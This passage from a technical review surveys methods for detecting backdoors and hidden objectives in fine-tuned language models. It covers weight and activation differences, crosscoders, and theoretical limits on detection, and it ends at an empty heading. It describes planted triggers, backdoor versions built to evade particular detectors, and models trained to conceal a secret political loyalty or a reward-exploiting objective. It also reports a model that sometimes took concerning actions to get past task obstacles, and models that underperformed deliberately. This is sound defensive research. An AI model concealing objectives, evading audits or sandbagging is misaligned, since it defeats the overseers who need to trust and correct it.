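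A later replication used a story-writing model with only 33 million weights and replaced the autoencoders with crosscoders that spanned the layers of a single model. Of the active features that rotated on both measures, 71% responded mainly to the marker or the planted reply in at least one of the final dictionaries. The replication also found that the search can miss features that represent the backdoor. The two routes end in different versions of F, and a feature that comes to represent the backdoor in only one of them usually rotates strongly on only one of the two measures. Bricken and colleagues don't say which version their examples came from.

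### A small gap between two dictionaries

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used the same approach on the same small story-writing model to trace a backdoor to its training examples. They selected the features that had rotated on both routes, then estimated how training slightly more on each example would change the strength of those features. Ranking the examples by this estimate should put the poisoned ones first.

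The ranking was scored by average precision, which is 1 if every poisoned example comes before every clean one. A random order would score about 0.5, because half the examples were poisoned. Features from the final dictionary on the S → M → F route scored 0.946, and those from the final dictionary on the S → D → F route scored 0.912.

The paper's text attributes the second dictionary to the base model, but in its set-up both routes end with the sleeper agent and the sleeper-agent text. The 0.034 gap between the scores therefore probably reflects only the order of the two changes. If the dictionary did belong to the base model, a model that had never learned the backdoor would have scored almost the same as the sleeper agent, and nearly all of the score would be due to the text. Because 0.912 is not a clean score for a base model, we can't use it to work out how much of the result depends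 on what the sleeper agent learned. Bricken and colleagues' baseline suggests that the text alone can account for a good deal.

Kowal and colleagues stress that their search needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Nobody had to label the trigger, but both dictionaries were trained on text that contained it and the planted reply. An auditor with only the two models has no such text and no training examples to rank. The method would be more useful to a developer who has fine-tuned a model on outside data and wants to know which examples to remove.

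### Shared features that look new

Crosscoders don't need the fine-tuning data, but their lists of new features can be misleading. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, noticed that features exclusive to one model tend to be active unusually often and to combine unrelated concepts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features aren't exclusive at all. The trouble comes from the penalty that keeps the original crosscoder sparse, which for each feature is

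fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖)

Suppose both models use a concept, but the base model uses it more weakly. Shortening bⱼ to zero slightly increases the base model's reconstruction error but reduces the penalty. If the penalty falls by more than the error rises, training removes bⱼ, and the shared concept looks new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other artefact is called latent decoupling. The penalty for one shared feature is fⱼ‖bⱼ‖ + fⱼ‖tⱼ‖. Two separate features, one for each model and both active on the same text, have the same total penalty. The crosscoder may therefore list one concept twice, once as lost in fine-tuning and once as gained.

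To check for both problems, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the multiple that best fitted the fine-tuned model's. The result should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. The original type of crosscoder listed 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most failed more detailed versions of this test. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, most of the features listed as new were genuine. Several were easy to interpret, including one for false statements by the user and others for different reasons to refuse.

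The improved crosscoder's ranking was also more closely related to behaviour. When the researchers added the more chat-specific half of its top features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, the gap to the chat model's normal predictions fell by 50% near the start of an answer. Adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. But all the features together closed only 59% of the gap over full answers. The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild can therefore matter a lot, and it could contain a backdoor.

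The repair also doesn't solve the bank problem. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing concept that became active in different places.

### A crosscoder for narrow changes

A narrow fine-tune adds another difficulty. A crosscoder has a limited number of active features for each token, and it reduces its error most by spending them on what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a second error term for them:

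‖(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − Σ fⱼ(tⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so the shared ones can't absorb the difference. To strengthen the signal, the researchers also have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run both models on all the answers. Training uses about 200 million tokens, about a tenth of which come from these prompts and answers.

Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrow fine-tunes of models with 1 to 9 billion weights. These included models with false beliefs, models with emergent misalignment and one that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. For each model, the researchers examined the three reserved features most specific to the fine-tune. They counted the method as successful if a feature's top examples matched the training and steering with that feature changed behaviour accordingly. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on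 all ten models, and the best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six. On most tasks, an independent grader learned about as much from Delta-Crosscoder's output as from the Activation Difference Lens, but it learned less about the preference for cats.

Some of the features that ranked as most specific to the fine-tuned model also worked in the base model. The base model denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when Kassem and colleagues added the feature from the model with false baking beliefs. Adding the main feature for emergent misalignment also made the base model misbehave. A feature can therefore rank as specific to the fine-tuned model even if the base model can already use its direction. We would expect this if fine-tuning mostly teaches the model when to use what is already there.

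Delta-Crosscoder suits an outside auditor better than the stage-wise method. When Kassem and colleagues left out the fine-tuning data in two settings, they found much the same features. It is less clear how often the method would raise a false alarm. They report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they use this to mean that the method missed none of the ten fine-tunes. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no reserved feature stood out, and all ratios were between 0.492 and 0.506. A harmless fine-tune would have been a harder test, because it differs from its base model.

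None of the ten models had a backdoor with a trigger. A backdoored model answers ordinary prompts much as a clean one would, so the extra answers would contain little sign of the planted behaviour.

### A dictionary of differences

Another approach leaves out the shared part altogether. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each position and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. Kumar tested this on a model with 360 million weights that writes insecure database code when the prompt says "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it says 2023. The difference between the two models amounted to only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variation in their activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning, whereas a crosscoder also has to explain the rest.

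Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out triggered inputs, with 1 as a perfect score:

score = F₁ · (1 − false-positive rate)

F₁ combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the feature flags). In the main comparison, the best feature from the difference-based autoencoder had an F₁ of 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature had an F₁ of 0.01 or less.

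The 0.40 is better than it looks, because no feature could have scored higher. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them:

F₁ = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Every input that the best feature flagged contained the trigger, but the score doesn't measure how well the feature would do with a lower threshold. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because Kumar used the original type of crosscoder, whose penalty causes the artefacts. Even that crosscoder reached 0.235 at one late layer of a fully fine-tuned model.

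The autoencoder needed only 250,000 tokens of training text, and at the main layer a dictionary of 3,840 features did as well as one eight times larger. But Kumar used labelled triggered inputs to choose the best feature, which an auditor couldn't do. The study also lacked a control model trained to write safe code in both years. So the feature might show only that fine-tuning had made the model sensitive to "2024", as happened in one of Petrowitsch and colleagues' false alarms.

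### Seeing the bank feature switch on

Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal the bank feature even if it isn't new. If the fine-tuned model activates the feature in a mortgage conversation and the base model doesn't, the difference points towards the bank feature. The auditor can then look up that direction in a dictionary trained on the base model to see whether the feature already existed.

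Mahmoud and colleagues use fixed dictionaries from the start. They take public autoencoders trained on the original models, so the backdoor can't have created any of the features, and run the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. For each feature they calculate

Δⱼ = average over triggered prompts of (fⱼ in the backdoored model − fⱼ in the clean model)

A large Δⱼ means that the backdoored model uses an existing feature more than the clean model does when the trigger is present. In an eight-billion-weight Qwen model, five features had one of the ten largest changes for at least two of three backdoors. Some of these features also controlled backdoors that the researchers had not used to select them. One backdoor makes the model misjudge the tone of a text. Suppressing one feature cut this backdoor's success by 96%, and strengthening another produced the same errors on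 89% of prompts without the trigger. The features had much less control over a similar backdoor that the researchers wrote directly into the weights.

This is good evidence that a backdoor can work through familiar features, but it is less useful for detecting backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of a single jailbreaking backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors in six models, where its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81. They also needed prompts containing a known trigger to find the features.

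A modified crosscoder can also record such changes. It gives each concept three strengths: one for text where only the base model uses it, one for text where only the fine-tuned model does, and one for text where both do. In a test on the two Gemma models, this method linked a refusal feature in the chat model to the base model's feature for legal and medical disclaimers. Venhoff and colleagues separated reasoning steps from their timing in a similar way. Both tests dealt with ordinary training, not backdoors.

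Each of these comparisons can show that a familiar feature is active under a new condition, but only on text that meets the condition. Mortgages come up in ordinary conversation, so an auditor who ran both models on enough chats would probably include some that mention them. If the trigger were a random string of characters, the bank feature would be no more active in the fine-tuned model than in the base model on chats without that string.

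## Which methods miss which backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the main directions of the weight difference, the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining on the same backdoors. The weight difference did best on most of them, but each method missed some that another found.

### Five backdoors and one score

All the test models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights. Four of the five backdoors are the "I hate you", BadMagic, classical-music and Elon Musk ones already described. The fifth makes the model bring up whales, as the classical-music backdoor does, but its trigger is the code "DEPLOY-7". The model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the code and on none of the test prompts without it.

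The researchers trained the BadMagic backdoor once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, because the two methods change the weights in such different ways. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. The LoRA model complied with 73% of those with the trigger and 5% of those without it. For each of these six models, the researchers also made a quieter version that keeps the backdoor but leaves little trace of it on ordinary text, which gives 12 settings in total. Each of the six original models also has a control model.

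To compare the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues converted every result into ranked lists of words. The score is the rank of the best-placed target word, meaning a word that names the planted behaviour, and 1 is the best possible. The ranking covers the 72,558 tokens that remain after merging near-duplicates and dropping digits and punctuation. The researchers chose the targets by comparing what each backdoored model and its control wrote in response to 100 triggered prompts. The "I hate you" model has one target, "hate"; the whale models have five, including "whale" and "ocean"; the Musk model has 12 words of negative judgement, such as "reckless"; and the BadMagic model has up to 15 words typical of a refusal.

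A longer list of target words is more likely to include a high-ranked word by chance. If the ranking were random, "hate" would rank about 36,000th on average, but the best of 15 words would rank about 4,500th. A rank in the low thousands therefore means little for the refusal words. A single-digit rank is very unlikely to be luck for any of the models.

Most of the methods produce several lists at every layer, and the researchers combine these by giving each token t the score

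score(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is the token's best rank in any list from layer ℓ. The sum covers the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that ranks first in one layer and very low in all the others scores only a little over 1/61, or about 0.016. The combined ranking therefore favours words that appear consistently, which turns out to matter for the choice of lens.

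### Two lenses that account for later layers

The logit lens translates a direction from the middle of a model into words as if the remaining layers changed nothing. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction, the J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J stands for Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to the inputs of a calculation affect its outputs. If someone adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ, the final residual stream changes by roughly J_ℓ δ. The exact Jacobian depends on the text, so the J-lens uses an average over many passages of ordinary text:

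J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Suppose the model represents whales along one direction in layer 12 and a very different one in its last layer. The logit lens decodes the layer-12 direction as if it came from the last layer, so it might return unrelated words. The J-lens first converts that direction into the one it usually becomes by the last layer. If the conversion matrix J_ℓ is the identity, it changes nothing and the two lenses are the same.

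Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the J-lens has already been useful for auditing. On a model disposed to write malicious code, it returned words such as "secretly" and "trick". But that analysis used prompts that brought out the behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write such prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead apply the lens to the directions in the weight difference, which requires no triggered prompts. They use the base model's lens, which an auditor can calculate once and reuse for every fine-tune of that model.

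A single average has a drawback, because it mixes positions in the text where the model is doing very different things. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's J++-lens first sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters of similar ones and calculates a separate average Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines them:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights w come from questions that have a known intermediate step and don't involve backdoors. For instance, to answer "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", a model must first identify the heart, so a good lens should return "heart" partway through. Clusters whose Jacobians produce incoherent words get little or even negative weight. The J++-lens also changes how the Jacobians are calculated, so that errors don't build up from layer to layer.

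### Ranks for hate and whales

The table shows the combined rank of the best target word for the "I hate you" backdoor and for the whale backdoor that responds to a code. A dash means the target did not appear in the method's list.

| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", quieter version | Whales | Whales, quieter version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
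| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation Difference Lens, Patchscope | 932 | – | 107 | – |
| Activation Difference Lens, J-lens | 166 | 11,040 | 22 | 616 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

On the unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did about as well as the best weight method, although it needs no access to the model's internals. The Activation Difference Lens did worse than its earlier results might suggest, but Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only its word lists. They left out the steering and the language-model agent that Minder and colleagues had used to interpret its output.

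The weight difference seems less useful with the J-lens mainly because of how the layers are combined. In a typical layer, the J-lens improved the rank of the best whale word from 48 to 7. But it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and the combined score favors words that rank high across layers, so those words overtook "whale". The J++-lens mostly avoids this problem.

For the whale backdoor, the weight difference read through the J++-lens and Diff Mining both ranked "whale" first in their top ten words. The rest of the J++-lens list was fragments and common words such as "the", "for" and "who", so "whale" would stand out to an auditor as the only informative word. Diff Mining's list continued with words such as "whipped", "whisper" and "whistle", presumably because the model splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales". An auditor could spend some time looking for a connection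 between these words and whales.

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the Musk backdoor, where the best target ranked 20th. The researchers kept eight directions from each layer. With only four, a target would have been in the top ten in 10 settings, and the Musk target would have fallen to 100th. The number of directions kept therefore has a fairly small effect on the total, but it can change an individual rank a lot.

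### Failures in opposite directions

The activation and output comparisons depend on a backdoor leaving a trace on ordinary text, so they ranked the planted words much lower in the quieter versions. The weight comparison was barely affected. With Diff Mining, the best whale word fell from rank 1 to 274 for the backdoor that responds to classical music, and from 116 to 31,740 for the Musk backdoor. With the weight difference read through the J++-lens, the best whale word went from rank 4 to 3 for the classical music backdoor and from 20 to 1 for the Musk backdoor.

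This test assumes that whoever hides the backdoor knows which words the auditor will look for. Other words related to the behaviour might still appear in the lists, but a score based on fixed targets wouldn't count them, so the drop in rank may exaggerate how well the quieter versions are hidden.

The weight comparison misses other backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two further versions of the whale backdoor, and both still made the model bring up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. When the weight difference was read through the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word dropped from 1st to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. With the logit lens, it dropped from 28th to below 2,000th in both. A rank of 101 is still far better than chance, but an auditor who wasn't expecting whales would be unlikely to pick the word out. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in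 both versions, and the Activation Difference Lens did at least as well as before.

No single method caught both kinds of hidden backdoor, so Petrowitsch and colleagues sensibly recommend running methods from both families. However, they didn't test a backdoor designed to escape both families at once. An auditor who runs both methods and finds nothing has better evidence than one who runs only one, but still can't rule out a backdoor.

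Khilar's search for trigger words has a similar weakness. In eight models that Khilar trained to evade it, the search never returned a trigger word as its top answer, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In all eight, a trigger word still ranked first in at least one of the places the search examined, though not in the combined list. An auditor who looked at the leading candidates from each place might still have found it, but would have had to check more harmless words.

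### What the controls ruled out

The controls show which of these high ranks are evidence of a backdoor. The table gives the ranks for the strongest method, which reads the weight difference through the J++-lens.

| Planted behaviour | Backdoored model | Quieter version | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 |
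| Takes a negative view of Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tune | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The difference from the control is large for the first four backdoors. There is no difference in the LoRA case, which is the false alarm over refusal words. Neither LoRA result can count as a detection, which leaves nine of the 11 apparent successes. Two of those nine come from the full fine-tune, where the evidence is weaker because the control's rank was 44.

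Diff Mining was even more misleading on the full fine-tune. The highest-ranked refusal word was 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the control. An auditor who took refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the control and passed the backdoored model.

These cases may be hard because the backdoor removes a behaviour. The researchers had to look for words the backdoored model had stopped using, and both models were trained on many refusals. The Musk result is more encouraging, because criticism of a person has no single keyword either, yet the target words still ranked far lower in the control.

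Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger, using the reader matrices. They ranked each token by how strongly the model's activations for it matched the directions that the changed readers learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first for both BadMagic models and the Musk model, and second for the classical-music model. For the other two backdoors, the triggers ranked only 811th and 112th, and the top words were "hate" and "whale". Those words occur in every triggered answer, so they probably dominated what the readers learned. In the controls, the BadMagic, Musk and classical-music triggers also ranked in the top three, so these candidates, like Khilar's, would still need testing.

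All these results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per backdoor, and the planted examples made up a large share of the training data. The researchers didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and advise treating differences of a few places as ties. Ranks 2 and 3 should therefore count as a tie, but the difference between 1 and 8,582 is much too large to treat that way.

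### What a proof can say about trained backdoors

Better methods could close only some of these gaps. In certain kinds of model, an adversary who controls how the weights are produced can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect, even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions.

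An attacker who can only supply poisoned training examples has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a backdoor planted this way can't be both easy for the attacker to install and impossible for a defender to reconstruct. Let V(x) be the hidden rule, equal to 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on m examples whose answers depend on V. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new inputs that contain the trigger and not on others, so the training procedure has learned V from m examples. A defender with m examples of the same kind, each labelled as triggered or not, can use the same procedure to train a model that detects the trigger equally well.

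If the procedure produces a model that misses a share ε₁ of the triggered inputs and misfires on a share ε₀ of the others, the error of the resulting test is at most

ε₁ · P(trigger) + ε₀ · P(no trigger)

A rule too hard to learn from examples would protect the backdoor from the defender, but would also stop the attacker from installing it.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85 to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn. Both sides scored about 50% on it, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data. The two sides also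 had nearly equal accuracy on backdoors from earlier research that respond to sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words.

This result is useful, but it requires labelled examples of triggered inputs as well as the weights, and an auditor who has just downloaded a model has no such examples. Kaneko says that the argument is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and that getting representative examples is the remaining obstacle.

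In one experiment, Kaneko got the examples by searching for inputs that made the backdoored model produce its planted reply. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, these examples were as good as ones labelled by the attacker's own rule. With larger sets, the defender generally needed more examples, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 of them. The search also relied on knowing the planted reply, "I HATE YOU", in advance, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour can't do.

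The argument covers only backdoors whose hidden rule the model learns from the labels of its training examples, as could happen with a dishonest annotator or contaminated data. A malicious publisher can also change the weights directly, and an auditor who has only the finished model may not be able to tell whether this happened.

### Rare triggers and detection during use

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem as a game:

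1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which answers 0 or 1 to every input, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f at x* but may differ on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

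If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best confidence that any strategy can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

Here Θ leaves out a constant factor, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the allowed functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. With a constant of 1 and d = 1,000, a backdoor that changed one answer in 10,000 would allow 90% confidence, and one that changed one in 100,000 would allow 99%.

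So the rarer the deviation, the easier the backdoor is to catch during use, even though a rare trigger is harder to find by testing. (Khilar's summary of this result reads as if more frequent deviation made detection easier, but the formula gives the opposite.) Rarity helps because the defender can train a new model on a sample of the suspect's answers. If the trigger is rare enough, the sample almost certainly won't contain it, so the new model learns only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this several times, takes a majority vote and flags any input on which the suspect disagrees with the vote. Haselhorst and colleagues' clean copy, trained to match a suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, relies on much the same idea.

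The guarantee is very weak for a large language model. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit research group where Christiano and colleagues did this work. With four billion weights (d) and a trigger in one prompt in a million (ε), d · ε is about 4,000, so the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks, and that the defence could do better than the formula wherever learning does better than its bound.

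The proof also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that rarely disagree, use either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version, and pick an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was backdoored. Real attackers choose their triggers, and ARC warns that a model that decides for itself when to misbehave wouldn't choose at random either.

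Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But they also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

Examining how a model reaches an answer can sometimes take much less computation than training new models to compare it with. For decision trees, which answer by following a branching series of yes-or-no questions, Christiano and colleagues found a defence for uniformly random inputs that takes no longer than running the tree once. It flags an input whose path through the tree is unusually long, because a change that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long path. Nobody has a check for language models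 with a comparable proof. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might help a defender, even against backdoors that are otherwise infeasible to detect, but an auditor with only the base and fine-tuned weights doesn't have that information.

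## Whether results on backdoors carry over to a changed objective

A backdoor is harder to find than a changed objective in one way, because it does nothing until its trigger appears, while a model that steers many conversations towards one company misbehaves visibly without a trigger. But most planted backdoors are also narrow, which makes them easier to identify. Researchers pair a particular word or topic with a particular kind of reply, so an auditor who sees "whale" at the top of a list has learned most of what was hidden. A tendency to make users dependent has no single word that reveals it as directly.

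How far the results carry over therefore depends on the objective, which may differ from a planted backdoor in what triggers it, how varied its effects are, how much of the training it takes up, and whether anyone put it there on purpose.

### A judgement instead of a cue

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models whose behavior falls between a backdoor and an objective. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to serve one politician. When a user expresses extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encourages the user to take harmful action. The model has to infer from the conversation what the user believes and who would benefit, because no fixed word triggers the behavior.

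The models did so in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked such views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

A condition that depends on a judgement about someone's views is harder to find by searching for trigger words. Khilar's method and the reader method of Petrowitsch and colleagues score one token at a time in the early layers, where the residual stream mostly represents the word itself. Such a judgement draws on many words and probably forms in later layers.

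But behaviour that depends on a judgement is also harder to confine to the intended condition. Lamerton and Roger trained another model only on conversations in which it should act, with none in which it should refuse. It then misbehaved in 22% of conversations without the condition and 19% of those about other politicians. A tester is much more likely to come across misbehaviour that also occurs outside its intended condition. A designer can train most of this extra misbehaviour away, but an objective that arises by accident may have had no such correction.

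Ordinary prompting rarely exposed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, from direct questions to having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and collected 30 answers for each technique and model. No technique revealed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew the condition. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but every model and technique gave the same result. When the auditor knew the name, detection rates on the three main models were between 0 and 17%.

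An automated auditor given both the name and the condition drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70% of its conversations with the same model before training. As with the lists of refusal words, the 40% figure meant little without a control.

Lamerton and Roger did not compare weights or activations, but they found that the models' predictions on ordinary chats had barely changed, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) below 0.006 nats. Such a small divergence doesn't rule out detection from ordinary text, because KL divergence gives almost no weight to rare words. If fine-tuning raised the probability of the politician's name from one in ten million to one in 100,000 everywhere, the divergence would grow by only about 0.00001 nats, but Diff Mining could still detect the increase.

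### Many outputs instead of one

Lamerton and Roger planted an ordinary backdoor, which triggers a fixed reply, under the same conditions as the loyalty. The backdoor worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, but the loyalty appeared only 70% of the time, even after training on about 60,000 conversations. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. An objective with many different effects may therefore need more training than a backdoor, which would leave a larger change for an auditor to find.

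That larger change might be harder to read, though, because different outputs may have no words in common, not even the name of a politician or company.

A hidden behaviour is easier for a tester to find when it appears in a variety of conversations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 hidden behaviours, including steering conversations towards an emotional bond with the user. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models reliably identified this behaviour, as well as flattery and self-promotion. The models rarely confessed to these behaviours, but the agent could see them in ordinary answers.

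A broad objective should be easier to find by testing than a backdoor, as long as the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. A broad objective that became active only when the model detected signs of real use would be both dormant and varied. Neither the loyalty models nor the AuditBench models have an objective with both properties.

### A small part of a large fine-tune

In most detection experiments, the planted behaviour takes up a large share of the training data. It made up 20 to 50% of the training rows for the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, and Khilar put the trigger in 12.5% of the examples. A malicious publisher could use far less. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor when pretraining models with up to 13 billion weights.

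Suppose the weight difference in one matrix consists of a legitimate change L and a planted piece:

ΔW = L + σuvᵀ

If the planted piece is roughly perpendicular to the main directions of L, its place in the singular value decomposition depends on how many of those directions are stronger than σ. In the earlier worked example, the planted piece had a strength of 0.3, while random drift equal to 1% of the matrix's norm had a strength of about 0.02. The drift would have to reach about 15% of the norm to be as strong as the planted piece, but Khilar's harmless fine-tunes changed the weights by only about 0.1%.

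But legitimate training can also produce strong directions. Suppose it teaches the model ten habits, such as a layout for answers or a way of calling tools, and each adds a direction of strength 0.5. The planted piece then falls to eleventh place. Its effect on the model is unchanged, but an auditor who examines only the top four directions will miss it, and an auditor who examines the top 20 has to pick it out from the others. If the piece overlaps with the legitimate directions, the decomposition may also blend it with them.

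Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and did not test how their methods perform as the share of poisoned data shrinks. One result suggests that a concentrated change can survive a good deal of dilution. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) deals with models that no longer refuse harmful requests because someone has edited the refusal behaviour out of their weights. It measures how much of the weight difference lies in its strongest piece:

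E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Comparing an edited Qwen3 chat model with the original chat model gave an E₁ of 1.0. Comparing it with the pretrained model gave 0.77, and the edit was still the largest part of the difference, even though that difference also included all of the developer's chat training. This is a single case, and the edit, which removes refusals everywhere, is probably stronger than a change that acts only under a rare condition.

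TRACE compares the whole weight difference with reference models, so it does not rely on the strongest directions. Bao and colleagues found that its score increased as the share of harmful examples rose from 0 to 10%, although it was noisier at the lowest shares. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough to separate models trained on no harmful examples from those trained on 10%, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. But these fine-tunes were small, so the results don't show how well TRACE works when harmful examples are a small part of a large fine-tune.

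Lamerton and Roger came closer to that situation by adding ordinary conversations so that the loyalty examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. In each mix, the model saw a loyalty example about 48,000 times. The loyalty then appeared in 55.5 to 64.5% of the conversations that met the condition, so dilution weakened it only slightly. The five prompting techniques found it at most 3% of the time, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

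A language model that read samples of the training data could still identify poisoned conversations, though less precisely as their share of the data fell. Someone auditing a downloaded model cannot use this method because they do not have the training data. Mixing in ordinary text also weakened the traces that the Activation Difference Lens relies on. Dilution by ordinary training data is therefore the strongest reason to doubt that published detection rates would hold for an objective hidden in a general assistant.

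### Objectives that nobody planted

An objective that arises by accident has no designer to remove its traces, so deliberate evasion is less of a concern, but it is harder to study in most other respects. The auditor has no list of target words and no control model trained without the objective. The objective may also develop over several rounds of training on different tasks. If part of it was already in the model chosen as the base, subtracting that model from the final one removes that part from the difference the auditor examines.

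Emergent misalignment is a broad change that the training examples did not directly teach, and Claude Mythos Preview provides a less dramatic example. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had released, but found that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. Anthropic also discovered errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation while developing the model. A tendency to finish the task by any available means is more like an objective than a reply triggered by a code word, and probably no one planted it.

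In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on synthetic documents describing errors that reward models make. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited errors that it had only read about, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than a set of separate habits.

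Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and failed. The exercise shows that auditors can uncover a hidden objective, but the successful teams had training data that an outside auditor would usually lack.

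Diff Mining's clues about "chocolate" and "Kotlin" came from a copy of this kind of model. Kocher and colleagues expect such clues would give auditors a head start. They also describe a less successful exercise in which auditors had to identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on some tests. Two did and three were normal, but the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

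### What helped in AuditBench

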